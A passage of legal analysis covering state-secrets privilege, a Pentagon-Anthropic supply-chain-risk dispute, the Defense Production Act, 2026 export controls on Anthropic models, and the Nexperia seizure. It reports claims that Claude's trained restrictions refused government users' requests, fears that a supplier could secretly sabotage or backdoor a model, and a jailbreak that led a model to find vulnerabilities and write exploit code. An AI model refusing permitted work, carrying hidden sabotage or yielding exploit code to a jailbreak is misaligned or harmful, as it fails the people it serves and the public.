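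The suit ended without the advocacy group having to prove its accusations. Ramos may have been right about the danger, but no outsider can check, and Restis could not argue against reasons he had not seen. The approach in *Crater* protects plaintiffs more because it makes the judge define the dispute before deciding that it cannot be litigated without the secret.

### A trade-secret suit over a classified model

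Nobody seems to have claimed the privilege in a lawsuit between AI developers yet, but it could easily come up in a trade-secret case. Suppose Developer A alleges that an engineer took its method for running a large model on small computers and gave it to Developer B. B answers that its own staff invented the method. B sells a commercial model and has also built an intelligence agency a version that runs on a classified network.

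To win, A must show that the method was secret and valuable, and that B acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. The head of the agency signs a formal claim covering the classified version's code, test results and uses. Following *Crater*, the judge first makes A list its alleged secrets. She then asks what each side can prove without the classified material.

| Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
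| B's commercial model also uses the method | The case goes on, but A probably cannot recover B's gains from the classified work |
| Only the classified version uses the method | A cannot prove use, though it may still prove that B improperly acquired the method |
| B's proof of independent invention is in the classified project | B wins if the judge finds that the defence is valid |
| The existence of the project is secret, and any questioning would reveal it | The judge dismisses the case |

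In the third situation, a defence is "valid" only if it would actually win, as the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held in 2007. If a judge accepted any plausible defence, B could escape liability merely by describing a document that A could never see.

In ordinary trade-secret cases, the judge can let each side's lawyers read the other's code under a confidentiality order. That would not help here, even if A's lawyers had security clearances, because the privilege removes the evidence from the case. A's best course is to sue only over B's commercial model. B would usually benefit from the privilege, but only the agency can invoke it, and the agency might also be a customer of A and might prefer that the two companies settle.

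### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Far more often, the government presents its security concerns to the judge and asks her to accept them. The fullest test of this approach involving an AI developer is a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The case shows how closely judges will examine officials' claims about an AI company, although it is not a private dispute because the government is the defendant.

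Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department nonetheless gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that no supplier should have a veto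 over the military.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. He signed the formal findings on 3 March.

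A supply-chain risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier whose products could expose its systems to sabotage or spying. Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It challenged the one under 10 U.S.C. section 3252 before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Congress requires challenges under 41 U.S.C. section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

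Lin suspended all the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

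### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under section 3252 and acted arbitrarily.

The department's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses testified that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version first. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version,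 and conceded that this risk exists with any AI model.

Lin concluded that the only concern specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, which the government attributed largely to the company's public criticism. Michael's memo complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought the department's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before Hegseth declared Anthropic a threat, he had considered declaring it essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

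Lin's order set aside the designation and the ban on contractors but left the department free to choose another supplier. She could not give orders to the president, who was not a party, but could stop agencies from carrying out his directive, as the courts did in the 1952 steel seizure case.

The department's supporters think Lin asked for the wrong kind of proof. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. A commander can face that uncertainty even if the supplier is honest and never touches the model after delivery. But the government had told Lin that it feared a "poisoned" model, and ordinary uncertainty about a supplier's terms is a weaker reason to call the supplier an adversary.

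### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's concern. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

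Lin had considered what seem to be some of the same events and found them of little significance. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had its requests refused because it was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

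Katsas also found no retaliation. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but could "discern no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department had kept trying to expand their relationship and continued negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults on social media because he thought the post was mainly about the contract.

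Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it was retaliation. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box".

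### Why the courts reached different results

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the judges were applying different statutes to different government acts.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Acts under review | The president's directive, the ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation | The exclusion under section 4713 |
| Source of the risk, in the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
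| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Proof of retaliation | Anthropic had to show that speech was a substantial motive; the government then had to show it would have acted anyway | Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion |
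| Notice | Due before the government acted, because it had shown no urgency | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion were enough |

The government conceded to Lin that Hegseth had no legal authority for the broadest measure, a ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit was considering a narrower exclusion, which covers contracts and subcontracts for the department's own work. A judge could consistently uphold that exclusion and strike down the wider ban.

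The wording of the statutes also matters. It is difficult to call an American supplier with a security clearance "an adversary" merely for insisting on a contract term, but Anthropic is plainly a "person". The harder question under section 4713 is whether a company "manipulates" a product by openly training it to refuse certain tasks. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. That objection seems strong, because courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and here those include sabotage and malicious tampering. If "manipulate" covers any design choice that a customer dislikes, nearly every software company is a supply-chain risk. The department can answer that it must also find that exclusion is necessary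 and that less intrusive measures are unavailable, but those requirements do little to constrain it unless judges enforce them.

Both courts looked for a reasonable basis in the department's records, so the formal standard of review on that point explains little of their disagreement. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its model and found none, while Katsas looked for evidence that Claude might fail to do what the military wanted and found it in Anthropic's own account of how it trains the model.

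The courts do disagree directly on retaliation. The timing cannot settle the matter because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal of the contract and a public criticism, and Michael's memo gives both as reasons for the designation. With such mixed evidence, the burden of proof matters a great deal, and Lin's rule put more of it on the government. But Katsas found no causal connection at all, which goes further than finding that Anthropic had failed to prove one. Assuming the department relied on the same memo for both designations, his finding is hard to reconcile with the memo's complaint about the press.

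On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The exclusion does not require that, but a contractor that uses Claude throughout its business may find it hard to prove that no work done with Claude reached the department.

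### TikTok and Ralls

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court largely deferred to a national security judgment about a technology company. Congress had required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The justices unanimously upheld the law. They assumed that it affected free speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest, unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary.

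In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court sided with the government because of its interest in keeping the data of about 170 million American users from China's government. TikTok called the danger speculative, but the Court replied that Congress may act on reasonable predictions about a foreign adversary, even without complete evidence. The Court relied on the data argument alone and so avoided the more awkward claim that China might manipulate what Americans see. It also decided the case without using the classified evidence the government had submitted. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that in a separate opinion because TikTok's lawyers could not see the evidence.

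In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute barred courts from reviewing his finding that the purchase threatened national security, but the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review the procedure. It ruled that because Ralls had property at stake, the government had to tell it about the action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The government could keep the classified evidence secret. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the Anthropic case, wrote the opinion.

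The court in *Ralls* therefore deferred almost completely on the danger but reviewed the process in the ordinary way. Lin cited the case to support her view that Anthropic deserved a hearing before the designation. A hearing might have been useful, because the company could have explained that it has no access to installed models. Lin also cited *Hesai*, decided nine days before her ruling, in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Defense Department should have let Hesai respond before finally labelling it a "Chinese military company". The full court may have to explain why Hesai was entitled to advance notice and Anthropic was not.

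### What makes deference stronger or weaker

Judges defer most readily to predictions about foreign governments. Officials have information about China, for example, that a court cannot easily obtain, and a judge who guesses wrong may do serious harm. Judges also defer more when Congress itself has made the judgment, as in *TikTok*, or when officials explain how a specific restriction would interfere with a specific operation, as the Navy did in its sonar case. The D.C. Circuit's April order suggests that courts defer still more during war, at least while they are deciding whether to suspend a measure.

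Courts should defer less to the government's claims about how a product works, because the company that built it may know more than the government does. Lin gave the department's account of Claude less deference in this way. The D.C. Circuit majority deferred more, partly because AI models are hard to inspect. Government lawyers made the same point to Lin in July, calling the models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But opacity is a poor reason to exclude one supplier when its competitors' models are just as opaque. The majority's argument is stronger when it relies on the restrictions that Anthropic deliberately trains into Claude.

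Officials lose credibility when they change their explanation, write it after announcing the decision, or continue to use the product they call dangerous. A measure that reaches well beyond the risk, as the ban on contractors' unrelated business did, also hurts their credibility. Judges owe officials no deference on what a statute or the Constitution means, even in a national-security case. *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026) reports that nearly 150 former judges urged the D.C. Circuit not to defer merely because the government had invoked national security.

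In a private dispute, the government usually makes its national-security claim through an official's declaration, and a judge can defer to some parts of it more than others. If Judge Brown has to weigh Cameron Stanley's declaration when she considers an injunction in the Southaven case, she should give considerable deference to his account of how the armed forces used Grok. But whether turning off some turbines would interrupt that use depends on engineering and spare capacity, and on those subjects xAI's records and the NAACP's experts could be at least as informative as the Defense Department.

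## Emergency orders over contracts and companies

An official can issue an emergency order to a company under an existing law, and the company usually has to obey before any court has reviewed the order. By contrast, a government that files a brief or claims secrecy has to persuade a judge. An emergency order can change how a private dispute ends without mentioning it, by moving one customer ahead of another, cutting off a supply, or taking decisions away from the people fighting over the company.

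### Putting the government's orders first

The main American law of this kind is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and to perform them before their other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Federal agencies use this power by attaching a priority rating to a purchase. These ratings probably affect government contractors more widely than anything else in the Act, according to Ramish, Prince and Amorosi (2025), in *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a rated order works like this:

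1. The agency gives its order one of two ratings, DO or DX. A DX order goes ahead of a DO order, and both go ahead of ordinary orders.
2. The supplier must normally accept, even if it has already promised its capacity to someone else. It can refuse if it does not sell the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale.
3. The supplier must deliver on time, but it has to delay other customers only if it could not otherwise meet the date.
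4. It puts the same rating on whatever it needs from its own suppliers, who must follow the same rules.

A developer that sells its model only with usage limits could invoke the right of refusal by arguing that it has no unrestricted version to sell. Anthropic might have argued this if Defense Secretary Hegseth had carried out his February threat to use the Act against it.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must make two findings before using Title I. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to defence, and any other way of meeting the defence need must risk seriously disrupting the civilian market. As worded, the Act requires these findings for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so an agency that rates a single contract probably does not need them.

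A supplier that fills government orders first may breach its contracts with other customers, so Congress protected suppliers from liability. Under the US Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (2019), nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A supplier can therefore comply without first settling whether the order is valid.

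The shield gives a company a defence but no right to reimbursement. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam, asked the government to repay what they had spent settling veterans' claims. The Supreme Court refused, partly for this reason.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those parts lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then extended them to 30 September 2026. The section shielding suppliers that obey valid orders is one of a few that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, so a supplier that obeyed such an order before a lapse keeps its protection. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would use the Act's funding to raise petrol and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production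 Act*, so it evidently considered at least the funding powers usable. In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years and confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit may not restrain a president much, because dozens of declared national emergencies are usually in force at once.

### Eastern's late jets

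The shield covers compliance with rules, regulations and orders, but officials often prefer to make informal requests. During the Vietnam War, the US government relied heavily on such requests, known as "jawboning", to persuade aircraft factories to put military work first. Douglas, which later became part of McDonnell Douglas, had agreed to build about 100 jets for Eastern Air Lines. It delivered 90 of them an average of about 80 days late. Eastern sued, and a jury awarded it about $24.5 million.

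In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the Fifth Circuit threw out a verdict against McDonnell Douglas for delivering aircraft late and ordered a new trial. The contracts excused delays caused by government priorities, and the judges held that this covered informal requests as well as formal ratings. They held that the Defense Production Act's protection from liability covered informal requests too. They reasoned that the government could have compelled the manufacturer to comply, so a company that cooperated early should not be worse off than one that waited for a formal order. McDonnell Douglas still had to prove that military work had caused the delays.

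The *Eastern* decision helps suppliers, but they would be unwise to rely on it. It depended partly on the wording of Eastern's contracts. Informal requests also leave little evidence of what officials wanted, so a supplier can easily present a commercial choice as a patriotic one. The same court was stricter about informal pressure in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), where Tyson argued that federal officials had directed it to keep its meat plants open during the COVID-19 pandemic. The court found that officials had strongly encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not directed it to. The ruling does not overturn *Eastern*, because it concerned whether workers' claims belonged in federal court, but it suggests that a company should get such a request in writing.

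### Two developers and one cloud company

Most AI developers rent at least some of their computing power, and an agency could use the Act to redirect it. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips. Developer A has reserved 60,000 of them for a year to train its next model, Developer B has reserved 30,000, and 10,000 are spare. The Defense Department gives B a rated contract for a military model. B passes the rating on to the cloud company in an order for another 30,000 chips. The cloud company fills the order with the 10,000 spare chips and 20,000 of A's, so A's training run finishes four months late.

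A can sue for breach of contract, but the shield would probably defeat its claim. The Act covers services as well as materials, so it very likely reaches rented computing power, although no court seems to have ruled on this. A would not win merely by showing that the Defense Department had issued the rating unlawfully. But if the cloud company took 25,000 chips from A and rented the extra 5,000 to someone who paid more, A could recover its losses on those 5,000, because the order did not cause those losses. The lawsuit would mostly be about how many chips were spare and how many B needed by the delivery date.

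If an official had only telephoned the cloud company, the company would have to rely on *Eastern*. The company's position would be much stronger if its contract with A excused delays caused by government requests and it had kept a record of the call.

A would probably do no better by suing the government. In 1918 officials requisitioned a steel company's whole output for the year, and a customer, Omnia, lost the cheap steel plate it had contracted to buy. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia v. United States* (1923) that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, and owed Omnia nothing. A patent owner, by contrast, can claim compensation under section 1498 if the government uses its invention. A might bear the whole cost of its delay while its competitor B gained from it. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to seek rated contracts of their own, beyond the government's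 payment.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The government can also cut off supply by forbidding it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

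The department relaxed the controls in stages:

- On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a limited group of American organisations. They numbered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
- On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of the models no longer needed a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter.
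- On 1 July Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, the controls did little to keep the capability from attackers. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding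 requests more often.

The legal basis became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department cited 15 C.F.R. section 744.22, a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia, and 50 U.S.C. section 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The first is a poor fit for an order covering all foreign nationals, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use.

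It is also doubtful whether using a model online counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a customer who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, while the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stay on the company's servers. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it. The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train a copycat model, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the rules let companies share compiled software with foreigners in the United States, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. In January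 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its law firm, Spencer Fane, noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access.

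Legion sued the government, but another customer might sue Anthropic. The Defense Production Act would not have protected the company from liability, because its protection covers only orders under that Act. Anthropic would have had to rely on its contract terms, or on the general rule that a government order can excuse a failure to perform. This defense would be strong against a French customer, whom the order covered. An American customer could argue that the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, and that the company did so because it could not check nationality. Anthropic would probably still win, since it had no time to build such a check, but its defense would be weaker if the same thing happened again.

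Although the government had not issued the order to settle a private dispute, it gained influence over Anthropic's future releases, because the company promised to give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and to assign staff to work with them. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry that the government could turn off the company's models.

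### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen, makes the simple chips that control headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes. It is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. The United States restricted exports to Wingtech in December 2024. At a meeting on 12 June 2025, American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia could lose access to the US market if Zhang stayed, according to court papers cited in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 29 September, the United States extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by a restricted one, which would include Nexperia.

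Zhang was already in conflict with senior European managers. They told the court that he had pushed Nexperia to order about $200 million of silicon wafers from a Shanghai company he controlled, when Nexperia needed at most $80 million worth. They also said that after they objected, he moved to take away their authority over Nexperia's bank accounts.

On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The Dutch government (2025) said he could now block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a European enterprise or Europe's supply of its chips. Normal production could continue.

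The next day, members of Nexperia's board took Zhang to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, a specialist company-law court. The court suspended him that day without hearing Wingtech. After an emergency hearing the following week, it found "valid reasons to doubt sound management", according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025). It kept Zhang suspended, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator.

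China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers searched for other suppliers, and Honda stopped work at a factory in Mexico. In late October, Nexperia's European management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese unit had not paid for them. By November, the export ban and the halt in wafer shipments were both causing the shortage.

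The United States and China then reached a trade agreement under which China would allow exports of the chips again. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called the suspension a "constructive step". Nexperia still has to tell the minister about any transfer of production equipment or knowledge between its sites, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

### What the minister did and what the court did

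Karremans did not remove Zhang or take any action on the shares, although early reports often described the whole episode as a Dutch government takeover. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) still refers to the government "effectively seizing control".

| | The minister | The Enterprise Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 30 September 2025 | 1 October 2025 |
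| Who asked for it | Nobody had to | Members of Nexperia's board |
| Purpose | Keep essential goods available to Europe | Protect the company while the court examines its management |
| Power | Block or reverse company decisions | Suspend a director, appoint another, move the shares to an administrator |
| Position in December 2026 | Suspended, apart from a duty to report transfers | Still in force |

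The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, which accompanied its ruling of 11 February 2026, states that the minister's order "plays no role in this decision". It adds that Wingtech's subsidiary, Yuching Holding, still owns the shares and has lost only its voting majority, and only until the proceedings end. The Dutch government likewise denies any responsibility for Zhang's suspension.

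Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on 26 November 2025, objecting to the speed of the first rulings and to the state's role in them, Just Auto reported. The minister and the managers acted in the same week, which does look suspicious, but the new American rule of 29 September could have prompted both. The two proceedings also overlapped in substance, since one of the court's reasons for ordering an investigation was evidence that Zhang had stopped keeping agreements with the economics ministry. The court can be independent of the minister and still give weight to the company's relations with him. It also gave reasons that any shareholder might have raised, above all Zhang's careless handling of a conflict of interest.

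Suspending the minister's order did not reunite Nexperia, because the court's measures continued. The February ruling attributes the split between the Chinese units and the rest of the company to those measures. In the last quarter of 2025, Nexperia lost actual control of five Chinese subsidiaries. It recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Revenue fell only slightly, to $2.04 billion, but that figure includes nine months of revenue from the Chinese units, so the 2026 accounts will show the damage more clearly.

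The conflict has since spread to more courts. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that in early November Nexperia sued Wingtech, its own Chinese unit and Zhang for damages it puts at $2 billion. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in a Chinese lawsuit. In one, Wingtech had asked for all of Nexperia's shares for free unless the Dutch investigation stopped. Most of the Chamber's new orders carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Wingtech's filings as reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling "has no legal effect within China", according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional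 ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The court-appointed officials may now ask investors whether they would buy a stake, but say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's share. Wingtech says the officials privately proposed leaving it with the Chinese business and giving outsiders control of the rest. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, told Reuters that the company's two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). Meanwhile, each half is building a supply chain independent of the other. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and the Chinese unit has looked for other sources of wafers.

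Karremans wanted to keep the chips available to Europe, but a Dutch order had no force at the plant in Dongguan, which was under the Chinese government's authority. Within weeks, European carmakers were short of chips. He may still have been right to act, since Zhang might otherwise have moved more technology and money out of Europe, and American restrictions might have cut off sales anyway.

### Montgomery Ward and the steel mills

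American presidents used to take over companies more directly, often because of a dispute between an employer and a union. During the Second World War, Montgomery Ward, a large retailer, refused to obey the National War Labor Board, which settled labour disputes. In April 1944 President Roosevelt ordered the seizure of company premises, and soldiers carried the chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office. The government soon returned the premises, but in December it seized stores and warehouses in seven cities.

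A 1943 law allowed the president to take over plants and facilities that produced things needed for the war. A federal judge ruled in January 1945 that it did not cover shops such as Montgomery Ward's. An appeals court disagreed by two votes to one, and the government returned the company's property before the Supreme Court could decide. The Army had trouble running the business in the meantime because the company's managers would not cooperate.

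In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike over pay. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to keep running them on the government's behalf. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed seizure under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either. It relied instead on the president's general powers under the Constitution.

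The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion pointed out that Congress had considered giving presidents a power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947 and had decided not to. Lawyers today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories:

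1. The president acts with the approval of Congress, express or implied. His power is then at its greatest, because he adds Congress's powers to his own.
2. Congress has said nothing. The president can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events more than on theory.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress. His power is then at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by holding that Congress had no say in the matter.

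Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Truman gave the mills back, and the union went on strike for more than seven weeks.

Karremans acted under a statute, which in Jackson's terms would be the strongest position. An American president who wanted to take over an AI developer would have much less to rely on. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to settle labour disputes expire, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts, and the act's power to requisition property also lapsed. A surviving section of the 1948 draft law allows the president to seize a plant if its operator refuses a compulsory order for military goods, but that section would be hard to apply to a dispute between founders. The export order of June 2026 falls into Jackson's strongest category if the export statute covers online access to a model. If it does not, the Commerce Department had no authority of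 its own to issue the order, and the government would have to rely on the president's constitutional powers.

### What an administrator could control in an AI developer

An American court could produce something like the Nexperia arrangement without presidential action. Under Delaware law, a judge can appoint a custodian to run a company whose directors or shareholders cannot resolve a deadlock. In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery appointed one for TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders could not agree, and ordered its sale. Many AI developers are Delaware companies, but their main assets would be harder to keep control of than a chip factory.

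The weights are the most valuable asset and the easiest to lose. An administrator could order the security team to revoke the former managers' access, but this would not help if they had already copied the weights. A minister with Karremans's powers could block a planned transfer of weights or cancel the sale of a data centre, but he could not reverse the copying of a file. If the weights were also stored in a foreign data centre whose staff answered to the suspended founder or to another government, the administrator would have the same problem as Nexperia in Dongguan, except that the foreign site could run the entire product on its own.

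Computing contracts are in principle easier for an administrator to control, because he can sign them and pay the bills, but he may still lose them. Cloud companies often supply a developer, invest in it and compete with it at the same time, and a contract may let them leave if control of the developer changes. In the United States, the government could use a priority rating to keep the chips available for defence work, and the cloud company would then be protected from claims by the customers it displaced. A rating does not provide funding, however, and a developer that depends on regular investment could run out of money while investors waited to see who would own it.

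Staff are the hardest part of a company to keep under an emergency order. Priority orders under the Defense Production Act cannot apply to employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. California, where many AI researchers work, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but three days later more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was reinstated within the week. An administrator with a court order would have been no better able than the directors to keep those employees from leaving.

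A government could even drive staff away by protecting the weights too strictly. Rozenshtein pointed out that an export control on the weights would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive them, but would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Some of those employees might know how to fix the fault that alarmed the government.

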